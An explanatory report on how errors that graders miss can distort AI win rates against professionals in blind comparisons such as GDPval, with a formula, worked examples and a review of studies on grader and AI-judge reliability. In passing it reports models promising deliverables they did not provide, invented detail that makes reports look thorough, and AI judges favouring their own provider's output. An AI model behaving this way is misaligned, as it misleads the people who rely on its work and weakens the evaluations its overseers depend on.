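# How undetected errors inflate AI win rates against human professionals

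## How blind comparisons produce a win rate

A blind comparison measures the quality of an AI system's professional work by having an expert choose between it and a human professional's work on the same job, without knowing which is which. For example, an accountant might receive a manager's request for a cash-flow forecast for a chain of shops, the sales ledgers and leases mentioned in the request, and two anonymous spreadsheets, one made by another accountant and the other by an AI system. The accountant reads everything, decides which spreadsheet does the job better and writes down the reasons. Experts in other fields judge their own kind of work, such as lawyers comparing briefs and nurses comparing care plans. After a few hundred comparisons, the organisers publish the percentage in which the experts preferred the AI's work, called the win rate.

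Each spreadsheet here is a *deliverable*, the finished work being judged. In other occupations, it might be a report or a slide deck. The *grader* is a professional in the relevant occupation who compares deliverables without knowing who made them. A comparison is a *win* for the AI if the grader prefers its deliverable, and a *tie* if the grader rates the two as equally good. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that the AI wins.

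Some published win rates count both wins and ties, while others count only wins. If 100 comparisons end in 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses, the AI has done as well as the humans, but its rate is 60% with ties and 40% without them. On either measure, a rate of 50% indicates equal performance only if graders never call a tie.

A *decisive error* is one that would make a grader who noticed it prefer the other deliverable, if that one is sound. An example is a spreadsheet that counts a shop's rent twice, so that the chain appears to run out of cash in March. A misspelt heading would not usually qualify. An error can be decisive even if no grader notices it.

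### The design of GDPval

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a large test of this kind named after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wage bill, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's work was digital, as classified by the AI model GPT-4o. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges.

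People who do these jobs wrote the tasks, drawing on work from their own careers. OpenAI required at least four years' experience, and the average was 14. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced in response. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average, and the writer revised it between rounds. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, 1,320 in all. OpenAI made five per occupation public, 220 in all, and ran its expert comparisons on those. An experienced professional needs about seven hours for the average task.

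Graders rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the AI cannot ask questions or revise a draft after feedback. The test excludes tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. A GDPval win rate therefore describes single attempts at clearly stated desk work.

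OpenAI had each model attempt each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model received nine judgments per task and 1,980 in total. The graders came from the same occupation as the task and justified every choice in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average.

Those 1,980 judgments give a less precise win rate than 1,980 independent ones would, because nine of them share each task and the same human deliverable, supplied by the task's writer. If all the judgments were independent, a score near 50% would have a sampling margin of about two percentage points either way. If the nine judgments on each task always agreed, the margin would be nearly seven points, the same as for 220 independent judgments. The real margin is somewhere in between. Hiring more graders would narrow it a little but wouldn't help with an error that every grader misses.

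### How far graders agree

Graders often disagreed with each other. The figure that OpenAI gives for agreement is 71%, and it does not mean that two graders reached the same verdict 71% of the time. In the later conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂ on the same AI deliverable, agreement is

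1 − |H₁ − H₂|

and the published figure is the average of this over pairs of graders. Two matching verdicts count as 1, a win against a loss counts as 0, and a win against a tie counts as half an agreement. The exact average is 70.8%. It leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which OpenAI's automated grader could not handle reliably.

Whether 70.8% agreement is high depends on how often graders would agree by chance. Two graders who tossed fair coins and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is higher when the model is weak, because graders usually prefer the human deliverable. Two graders who each picked the human deliverable at random seven times in eight would agree 78% of the time without reading anything. This partly explains why agreement in GDPval is highest for the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues add that weak deliverables are easier to tell from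 the human ones. As models improve, the choices get closer and one grader's verdict becomes less useful for predicting another's.

Graders can also agree without being accurate. If two accountants both overlook the double-counted rent and prefer that spreadsheet, their agreement score is still 1, the maximum. A high score would show that graders apply similar standards, and perhaps that they miss the same errors.

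The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. Patwardhan and colleagues concede in a footnote that graders may have been able to guess the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who correctly identified AI work might check its figures more carefully or mark it down out of distaste. The paper contains no test of how often graders guessed or how guessing affected their judgments, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

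### The scores so far

Published scores have risen quickly. The 2025 figures below come from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Published | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | wins only | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | wins only | 29.1% |
| o3 | 2025 | wins only | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | wins only | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | wins or ties | 47.6% |
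| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | wins or ties | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | wins or ties | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | wins or ties | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | wins or ties | 84.9% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at the launch. Graders rated its deliverables as good as or better than the human ones in 47.6% of comparisons. The first version of the paper describes this as "just over half" the tasks, which the conference version corrects to "just under half". Seven months after the launch, GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, and graders preferred the human deliverable in the other 15.1% of comparisons.

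A rise of 37 points is too large to be explained by sampling error, but a small gap could be. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard model, which is not enough to conclude that Pro does worse work.

The two halves of the table do not join up neatly. Wins alone and wins with ties are different measures, and OpenAI gave no split between them for the 2026 models in that announcement. (The research group Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval results, notes that the public leaderboard carries both measures.)

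It is also unclear whether people or an automated grader produced the 84.9%, because OpenAI did not say in the April 2026 announcement. This matters for any argument about overlooked errors, since an AI grader and an accountant may not overlook the same ones. The automated grader, which OpenAI built alongside its human graders, is a version of GPT-5 that reads the two deliverables and a scoring rubric and picks a winner. On the measure described above, it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. It agreed with the experts less when judging output from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models tend to favour their own output, and they recommend human experts as the better method.

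OpenAI has since released stronger models and still uses GDPval. Its economists compared GPT-5.6's gains on the benchmark across 19 kinds of business department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), but the article gives no overall score. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and OpenAI's announcement of it included no GDPval result, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted in an article on the model's puzzle-solving test results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a variant called GDPval-AA, whose scores are not interchangeable with the win rates in the table.

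### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate summarizes graders' preferences. In each comparison, a grader judges whether the AI's deliverable is better than one particular human deliverable. Both may be correct, or both may be wrong, with the AI's error harder to spot. An AI with an 84.9% win rate could therefore produce work that is almost always fit to use, or work that needs correction much more often than 15.1% of the time.

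The win rate also ignores how serious each loss is. A forecast that loses because its charts are ugly lowers the rate as much as a care plan that loses because it would injure the patient. Two systems could therefore both win 85% of comparisons even if one of them lost only on matters of taste. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the severity of GPT-5's losing deliverables in a separate exercise, but those ratings don't affect the headline score. The paper uses the headline score in its estimates of the time and money AI could save, and acknowledges that these estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

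Appearance, however, counts for a lot, because graders judged structure, style and formatting as well as correctness, as a client would. Claude Opus 4.1 led the 2025 results and did especially well on aesthetics such as document formatting and slide layout. At one point, over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares. After OpenAI wrote a new prompt, mostly about checking the formatting page by page, the squares disappeared and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Graders can fairly reward this, since black squares do make a PDF worse. But they can see a black square at a glance, while they will find the double-counted rent only if they add up the column.

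Graders' written reasons show what drove each choice, but not which errors the graders missed. Patwardhan and colleagues had a model sort these reasons into types of failure, and found factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's samples, 2.7% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 3.2% of Grok 4's and 3.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Omitted content came up more often for all four. The researchers conclude that factual errors are relatively rare, but the evidence shows only that graders rarely *mentioned* them. The percentages leave out any false figure that nobody spotted, and any that a grader spotted but did not write down because the deliverable had already lost for some other reason.

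The accountant from the beginning may well choose the spreadsheet that counts the rent twice, because its summary page is clearer and its totals look reasonable. If the AI made that spreadsheet, the accountant records a win that a more careful check would have turned into a loss. If the human made it, the AI loses a comparison it deserved to win. Graders can make both mistakes in the same test, and there is no reason to assume they make them equally often. If they make one more often than the other, the published win rate will be too high or too low.

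## How missed errors change the win rate

How much missed errors distort a win rate depends on how often each side's work contains a decisive error, how often graders notice, and how the deliverables compare on everything else. A short formula relates these quantities to the reported rate. The formula is an illustration created for this report, not a published result, and the error rates in the examples are hypothetical.

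### The formula

The *error rate*, e, is the share of deliverables from one source that contain a decisive error. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of those errors that graders notice. The subscripts A and H mark AI and human work. If 30% of the AI's spreadsheets contain a decisive error and graders notice 40% of those errors, then 12% of the spreadsheets have an error that graders notice and 18% have one that they miss. That 18% is the *missed-error share*, m_A = e_A(1 − d_A).

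Let a = e_A·d_A and h = e_H·d_H be the shares of AI and human deliverables in which the grader notices a decisive error. A grader who notices an error in only one of the two deliverables prefers the other. A grader who notices an error in both, or in neither, has to choose on other grounds, such as clarity or layout, and then prefers the AI deliverable with probability q. If noticed errors on the two sides are independent of each other, the AI's win rate is

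W = q[(1 − a)(1 − h) + ah] + h(1 − a)

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the grader notices errors in both deliverables or in neither. The last term is the probability that the grader notices an error only in the human's work, in which case the AI wins regardless of q.

Replacing a with e_A and h with e_H gives the rate that graders would report if they noticed every decisive error. *Inflation* is the reported rate minus this full-detection rate, so it is negative when the reported rate is too low. For now, we assume that every comparison ends in a win or a loss.

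### A worked example

Suppose 30% of AI deliverables and 20% of human ones contain a decisive error, and graders prefer the AI's work 60% of the time when errors don't decide the comparison (q = 0.60). Graders who noticed every error would prefer the AI's work in 512 of 1,000 comparisons.

| Where the decisive errors are | Comparisons | AI wins under full detection |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deliverable | 560 | 336 |
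| Both deliverables | 60 | 36 |
| AI deliverable only | 240 | 0 |
| Human deliverable only | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 512 |

Now suppose graders notice 40% of the AI's errors and 80% of the human ones. Then a is 0.12, h is 0.16, and the reported win rate rises to 59.6%. Nothing about the work has changed. Other detection rates give other results from the same deliverables:

| AI errors noticed | Human errors noticed | Reported win rate | Inflation (points) |
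|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 51.2% | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 59.6% | +8.4 |
| 60% | 60% | 54.4% | +3.2 |
| 80% | 40% | 49.2% | −2.0 |

The 8.4 points are a net figure. Per 1,000 comparisons, graders wrongly give the AI about 98 wins and wrongly deny it about 14. In about 86 of the 98, only the AI's deliverable contains an error, the grader misses it, and the grader prefers that deliverable on other grounds. In the other 12 or so, both deliverables contain an error and the grader notices only the human's.

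### Equal detection is not enough

The third row of that table is the surprising one. Graders notice 60% of the errors on both sides, which sounds fair, and the AI still gains three points. An approximation for small error rates explains why:

inflation ≈ q·m_A − (1 − q)·m_H

If only the AI's work contains an error, the AI loses the comparison when the grader notices the error and wins with probability q when the grader misses it. Each missed AI error therefore adds q of a win on average. If only the human's work contains an error, the AI wins when the grader notices it but wins only with probability q when the grader misses it, so each missed human error takes away 1 − q of a win on average. At q = 0.60, a missed AI error adds 0.6 of a win for the AI, and a missed human error takes away 0.4.

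The approximation ignores comparisons in which both deliverables contain errors. The exact expression subtracts a further (2q − 1)(e_A·e_H − ah), which lowers the estimated inflation in the 59.6% case from 9.2 points to 8.4.

Equal detection therefore gives an unbiased win rate only by coincidence. At q = 0.60, the two terms cancel when the AI's missed-error share is two-thirds of the human's. Under equal detection, the missed-error shares have the same ratio as the error rates. That ratio is 1.5 in the example, so missed errors raise the AI's win rate. If the AI's error rate is 5% and the human's is 30%, the ratio is one-sixth and missed errors lower the AI's win rate. Graders who notice half the errors on each side then report 64.6% instead of the 69.3% that full detection would give, because most of the errors they miss are in the human's work.

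Graders can miss a larger share of the AI's errors than of the human's and still report a win rate that is too low for the AI. If the AI's error rate stays at 5% and the human's at 30%, and graders notice 40% of the AI's errors and 60% of the human's, the reported rate is 66.1%. That is three points below what it would be if they noticed every error, because the AI makes so few errors that graders have few to miss.

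When graders are equally likely to notice errors in the AI's work and the professional's, the reported win rate moves closer to q, the win rate on everything except correctness, as graders miss more errors. The reported rate is exactly q if they notice no errors, and about halfway between q and the full-detection rate if they notice half.

The value of q is important for strong systems. At q = 0.85, each missed AI error adds 0.85 of a win, while each missed human error subtracts only 0.15. The reported win rate is too high whenever the AI's missed-error share is more than about 18% of the human's. A system that graders usually prefer on presentation can therefore have an inflated win rate even if it has far fewer missed errors than the professionals.

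The value of q also depends on whether ties count for the AI. Suppose that when errors do not separate the deliverables, graders choose the AI's 40% of the time, choose the human's 40%, and call a tie in the other 20%. Then q is 0.6 if ties count for the AI and 0.4 if only wins do. If graders miss a decisive error in 10% of the deliverables from each side, the wins-or-ties rate is about two points too high and the wins-only rate about two points too low. A missed AI error can turn a loss the AI deserved into a tie, which raises only the wins-or-ties rate. A missed human error can turn a win the AI deserved into a tie, which lowers only the wins-only rate.

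*Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) restates a standard result from epidemiology about a similar problem, counting cases of a disease in two groups. If the count misses the same share of cases in both groups and includes no false ones, the ratio of the two risks is correct, but the difference between them is not. In the example with 60% detection on both sides, graders see errors in 18% of AI deliverables and 12% of human ones. The ratio of 1.5 is correct, but the gap is six points instead of ten. A win rate depends on a weighted difference between the two shares, so it can be wrong even when the ratio is correct.

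Unequal detection also distorts the ratio of AI errors to human errors. If graders detect 40% of the AI's errors and 80% of the human's, they notice errors in 12% of the AI's work and 16% of the human's. Counting the errors in their written comments would suggest that the AI makes fewer, when it actually makes 1.5 times as many. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) bounds the true ratio by dividing the observed ratio by an assumed worst-case ratio between the two detection rates. Here, dividing the observed ratio of 0.75 by the detection ratio of 0.5 gives the true ratio of 1.5.

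### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Graders also make mistakes unrelated to hidden errors, such as when they are tired or judge the same close call differently on different days. If these mistakes reverse 10% of verdicts, whichever side deserved to win, an AI that deserves 70 wins in 100 keeps 63 of them and gains 3 of the 30 it deserved to lose, so its reported win rate is 66%. An AI that deserves 30% gets 34%, and one that deserves 50% still gets 50%.

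Random mistakes pull every win rate toward 50%. On their own, they would make high published win rates too low. If they reversed 10% of verdicts, a reported rate of 84.9% would correspond to a true rate of 93.6%.

GDPval contains some evidence of how often verdicts might reverse. Patwardhan and colleagues showed GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts, and 23% of the new ratings put the AI's deliverable ahead of the human's. They compare this figure to the ordinary level of disagreement between graders. The figure does not show which side grading mistakes favour, because the second group rated only losses, and rechecking losses can only raise the AI's win rate.

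Disagreement between experts can also be systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses in a mental-health safety test. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and when one gave high scores the others systematically gave low ones, which the paper attributes to their different clinical frameworks. If most graders in an occupation shared one framework, the average of their verdicts would still reflect that framework.

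Two numbers describe grading mistakes in general: the share of deserved wins that graders record as losses, and the share of deserved losses that they record as wins. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a classical relation in which the measured rate is a straight-line function of the true one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that it covers win rates too:

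reported rate = true rate × (1 − share of wins recorded as losses) + (1 − true rate) × share of losses recorded as wins

Graders can mistakenly record deserved losses as wins and deserved wins as losses. If the two error rates are equal, they pull the recorded win rate toward 50%. If they differ, they pull it toward another value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with an AI judge whose two error rates are 30% and 10%. If graders recorded 30% of deserved losses as wins and 10% of deserved wins as losses, the errors would pull the win rate toward 75%. A true win rate of 50% would be recorded as 60%, 75% would stay at 75%, and 90% would be recorded as 84%.

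When graders miss errors, they almost always get one kind of verdict wrong more often than the other. In the 59.6% example, they record 20% of the AI's deserved losses as wins but only 3% of its deserved wins as losses. If they notice 60% of the errors in both the AI's and the professionals' work, those shares are 13% and 6%. The rule that mistakes pull the win rate toward 50% assumes the two shares are equal, so it does not apply here, even when graders are equally observant about both kinds of work.

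Statisticians call this distinction differential versus non-differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification non-differential when it is equally likely in the groups being compared. With some exceptions, this makes a real effect look smaller. Misclassification is differential when it is more likely in one group than the other. Error rates that are only nearly equal can exaggerate an effect, as examples in *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* show.

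*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated how much missed infections can bias a comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When tests missed the same share of infections in both groups and gave no false positives, the estimated odds ratio was typically 1% to 3% too high. When they caught 97.5% of infections among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, it was 9% too high. Swapping those two detection rates made it 4% too low.

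Blinding graders does not rule out this bias. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) explains that in a randomised trial, the treatment itself can make the outcome easier or harder to detect, and the resulting bias remains even when nobody knows who received what. Similarly, a grader who doesn't know which spreadsheet came from the AI may still check it less carefully because its layout is tidy.

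Jiapeng Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) measured differential error in AI judges. Three judges decided whether coding agents had fixed 250 real software issues, and Li checked their verdicts against the results of each project's tests. The study compared 20 pairs of agent versions. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, Li detected a difference in the judge's mistakes that distorted the comparison. On separate customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

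Jiapeng Li also writes the effect as an equation. The measured gap between two systems equals the true gap multiplied by a number that reflects the judge's accuracy, plus a term for the difference in how the judge treats the two. Suppose the multiplier is 0.7 and the judge's uneven treatment takes two points from the better system. A true lead of 20 points is then measured as 12, but a true lead of two points is measured as a deficit of 0.6, so uneven mistakes can reverse the result of a close contest.

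Fiedler found such a reversal on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models were 0.3 points apart in true accuracy, but the raw verdicts of the AI judge Mistral Large put the less accurate one ahead by 4.6 points. The same algebra applies to GDPval, but the sizes do not carry over because Fiedler's judges marked one piece of work at a time and were not human professionals.

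### Agreement cannot reveal an error that everyone misses

Hiring several graders for each deliverable helps if they miss different errors. If each grader has an independent 40% chance of noticing a given AI error, at least one of three graders will notice it 78% of the time.

Suppose instead that every grader catches the same 40% of the AI's errors and no grader catches the other 60%. The detection rate is still 40% and the reported win rate is still 59.6%, but adding a second or third grader doesn't catch any more errors.

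Graders agree more often in the worse case, when they miss the same errors. Two graders who notice errors independently would agree 52% of the time about whether a flawed deliverable contains an error, while two who notice exactly the same errors would always agree. GDPval's 70.8% agreement is therefore not evidence of how much its graders miss.

Taking a majority vote can make matters worse. If three graders each have an independent 40% chance of noticing an error, two or more of them will notice it only 35% of the time. The one grader who added up the column gets outvoted by the two who did not. (GDPval's score counts individual judgments, which avoids this but leaves the missed errors in.)

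*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, where annotators may agree closely on labels for student engagement, but an AI will still overlook pupils who are quiet but engaged.

Agreement among AI judges can be weak evidence that they are right. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports a test by the team behind Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbot answers. The team had twelve AI models judge 1,460 of these contests. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. A human vote is an imperfect measure of which answer is better, but twelve independent judges of even modest accuracy would rarely all choose the wrong one. In the paper's own comparisons, judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same items, and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

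*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines AI judges that share mistakes with the models they judge. A judge that gets a question wrong cannot give credit for the right answer. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. A human grader can have the same problem. An accountant who misremembers a tax rule will pass any spreadsheet that makes the same mistake, and another accountant may be more likely than an AI to have learned that mistake from the same source. The grader would then miss human errors, which would lower the AI's win rate.

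### One win rate fits many explanations

The formula has five unknowns: two error rates, two detection rates and q. A published win rate is one number. Very different situations can therefore produce the same score, as these three do:

| e_A | e_H | d_A | d_H | q | Reported | Full detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.60 | 59.6% | 51.2% |
| 0% | 0% | – | – | 0.596 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
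| 5% | 40% | 55% | 55% | 0.50 | 59.6% | 67.5% |

In the first row, the AI is barely ahead of the professionals and its measured win rate is too high, while in the last row it is well ahead and its measured win rate is almost eight points too low. Statisticians call quantities like these *non-identifiable*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can determine them. A million more comparisons would establish the 59.6% very precisely but would not rule out any of the three rows.

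Publishing wins, ties and losses separately would give two independent numbers instead of one, but it would also add an unknown, because graders' preferences would then have to account for ties. Graders' written reasons help more because they can be used to estimate a and h, but they still cannot separate the error rate from the detection rate. If graders mention decisive errors in 12% of the AI's deliverables, the true error rate could be 12% with perfect detection, 30% with 40% detection, or 60% with 20% detection.

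Medicine has the same difficulty when no perfect test exists for a disease. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* notes that with one test per patient there are more unknowns than observations, so researchers have to supply prior assumptions about the test's accuracy, and the answer is sensitive to those assumptions. More tests add information. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* works through the case of three tests on one population. Three positive-or-negative results make eight possible patterns, which supply seven independent numbers once the total is fixed. There are also seven unknowns, namely how common the disease is and two accuracy figures for each test.

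GDPval has three graders per deliverable, which looks promising, but the calculation assumes that the tests err independently, and the errors that matter here are the ones all three graders miss. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compared laboratory methods for reading a gene variant, explains that the analysis would overestimate the methods' accuracy if they tended to err together. It found no convincing sign that they did, but professionals with the same training, looking at the same tidy spreadsheet, have more reason to err together.

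Two error rates can be hard to separate even in a simple comparison. Tianyi Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, studied AI judges whose chance of a mistake depended on whether the better text came first or second. When a judge saw each pair once in each order, the two rates appeared in the equations only in combination, so it was impossible to tell which was which from the data. Repeating one order more often than the other separated them. Extra verdicts are therefore useful when the organisers vary something that affects one unknown more than another. For missed errors, this means using information from outside ordinary grading, such as deliberately planted mistakes.

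### How many verdicts would have to change

Even when a win rate can't be corrected for missed errors, its sensitivity to them can be tested. GPT-5.5's 84.9% counts wins and ties, so the AI's deliverable won or tied in 849 of every 1,000 comparisons. To lower the score to 50%, 349 of those 849 results, or 41%, would have to become losses. If closer checking also turned some of the 151 losses into wins, more than 349 would have to change.

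The formula gives the share of GPT-5.5's deliverables that would need to contain a hidden decisive error for its true score to be 50%. In the extreme case, graders noticed no decisive errors at all, and the whole 84.9% reflects preference on other grounds. That share would then be 41% if the human deliverables were all sound, and 53% if 20% of them also contained a hidden decisive error.

OpenAI's score includes ties, so the AI would already be behind the professionals at 50%. If a fifth of the comparisons had been ties, and wins and ties were equally likely to turn into losses, the AI and the professionals would be level once 33% of the 849 wins and ties had changed.

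Missed errors would have to be very common to overturn the finding that graders prefer GPT-5.5 over human professionals. Far fewer could change how models rank against each other. GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 would disappear if just over 2% of its wins and ties should have been losses and GPT-5.4's score stayed the same. The share of missed errors needed to overturn the finding of year-on-year progress is somewhere between these two. If newer models make errors that are harder to see, as some measurements of AI judges suggest, part of the rise in scores could come from graders missing more errors.

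### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that AI and human errors are independent. They probably are not, because some tasks are harder than others and a confusing lease may lead both the AI and the human to make mistakes. But the overlap has little effect on inflation. In the example with 40% and 80% detection, inflation was 8.4 points assuming independence. It would be 6.5 points if the AI also erred on every task where the human did, and 9.2 points if their errors never coincided.

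The chance of catching an error in one deliverable may also depend on the other, since the grader sees both together. If two spreadsheets give different cash balances for March, the grader has a reason to look more closely, so an error in one is easier to notice when the other is right. If both contained the same mistake, the balances would match and the grader would probably miss it. But neither side would gain, because the choice would rest on other grounds whether the grader noticed both errors or neither.

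A correlation between errors and presentation would have a larger effect. The formula uses one value of q for all deliverables, but those with missed errors may also be worse in other ways. In the example, 18% of the AI's deliverables contain a missed error, and at q = 0.60 these add 10.8 points of inflation before any offset from missed human errors. That would fall to 7.2 points if graders preferred such deliverables only 40% of the time, and rise to 14.4 points if they preferred them 80% of the time, perhaps because invented detail makes a report look thorough.

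Deliverables can also contain more than one decisive error. If every flawed AI spreadsheet had two, each with an independent 40% chance of being noticed, graders would notice at least one of them 64% of the time, and inflation would fall from 8.4 points to 4.3. Under these conditions, deliverables with several errors tend to lose, and the AI's win rate is inflated most by single mistakes in otherwise good deliverables.

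Real graders differ about which errors are serious enough to decide a comparison. One accountant might reject a forecast for counting the rent twice, while another might notice the error and still prefer the forecast for the rest of its analysis. If a noticed error decided the verdict only half the time and otherwise had no effect, the AI's win rate would be 55.3% if graders caught every error, while the reported rate would be 59.7%, an inflation of 4.4 points. The reported rate hardly changes, but missed errors account for less of it.

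Graders can also see errors that are not there. A lawyer may mark down an unfamiliar but valid citation, or a grader who recognises an AI's style may look harder for faults and report one that doesn't exist. If graders wrongly saw a decisive error in 10% of the AI's sound deliverables and in none of the human ones, inflation in the example would fall from 8.4 points to 4.4. Even a low rate of false alarms can bias results substantially, because sound work is usually more common than flawed work. In the Covid-19 vaccine simulation, a false-positive rate of just 1% biased the estimated odds ratio by 8% to 38%, more than most of the gaps in detection did.

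## Whether graders miss AI errors more often than human errors

In the worked example, graders caught 40% of the AI's errors and 80% of the professionals', which made the AI's reported win rate too high. Swapping the two rates made it too low, so it matters which rate is higher in practice. One argument is that graders will catch fewer of the AI's errors because its work looks careful even when it is wrong. Experiments support parts of this argument well, but no published experiment appears to have measured both detection rates on the same professional tasks, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

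### The argument from polish

A cash-flow forecast may have thousands of cells, and a grader with an hour or two for both deliverables has to choose which ones to check. Presentation is one guide, and a sensible one for human work, since an accountant who labelled every column and tidied the summary page was probably also careful with the calculations.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating answers from several language models over three rounds relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people's general impression of an answer can affect how they judge its facts. They paid crowdworkers to mark errors in AI answers and included some answers written for a different question. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though irrelevance doesn't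 make facts wrong and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. A good impression may well have the opposite effect and make people overlook real errors.

An AI system can easily add headings, a summary page and confident prose to any forecast, right or wrong, so its tidiness is weaker evidence of care than an accountant's. Even deliberate hedging may not make it seem much less confident. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to AI medical advice, participants tended to see the chatbot as confident whether the researchers had worded its advice confidently or tentatively.

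Together, these points imply that graders will check the AI's flawed work less carefully than the professionals', even if they don't know which is which. Suppose graders notice 80% of the errors in untidy deliverables and 40% of those in tidy ones. If 90% of the AI's flawed deliverables look tidy and 50% of the professionals' do, graders will notice 44% of the AI's errors and 60% of the professionals'.

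The argument is weakest in assuming that only the AI's flawed work looks tidy. GDPval's professionals were experienced and revised their tasks between reviews, so their flawed work may look tidy too. Much of the AI work did not look tidy. Patwardhan and colleagues found egregious formatting errors in 86% of GPT-5's PowerPoint files before they changed its prompt. Graders in 2025 may even have checked GPT-5's slides more closely than the professionals' work because the slides looked careless, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. The argument should fit better as models learn to format their files properly.

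### Suspicion and conspicuous errors

A grader who recognises AI work may also distrust it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review proposed code changes written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trust AI-written changes less, and 61% said they demand more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 19% would block a human-written change and 44% would block an AI-written one.

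Reviewers' behaviour is less clear than their stated views. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label made no statistically detectable difference. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) similarly reports that the author's stated seniority swayed reviewers but the disclosure of AI use did not. In a smaller laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, however, 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and did better, when they knew that an AI had written the code they were repairing.

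Experts don't always defer to AI either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight when combining them with their own reading of a scan.

In a blind comparison, graders' suspicion of AI can help them catch its errors only if they guess the source correctly, and people are not good at this. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. It also covers two studies, each with eight surgical reviewers, who struggled to tell AI-written personal statements or research abstracts from human ones.

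Guessing at that level would have only a small effect. Graders as accurate as the lecturers would suspect AI authorship in 57% of the AI's deliverables and 36% of the professionals'. If suspicion raised their error detection rate from 50% to 80%, they would notice 67% of the AI's errors and 61% of the professionals'. The difference could be larger in GDPval, where a grader sees whole files instead of a page of prose and where Grok occasionally gave its own name.

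Suspicion might also change a verdict without exposing any error. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes earlier findings that people rate AI-written medical advice highly when they don't know its source, and that across various fields they have reservations about content they know came from AI. A grader could mark a spreadsheet down because it feels machine-made, without noticing that it counts the rent twice. In the formula, this lowers q, the preference without visible errors, but doesn't change d_A.

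A better reason to expect high detection rates is that any grader will notice some AI errors, such as a missing spreadsheet. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Gemini and Grok frequently promised a deliverable but didn't provide it, ignored the reference data or used the wrong file format.

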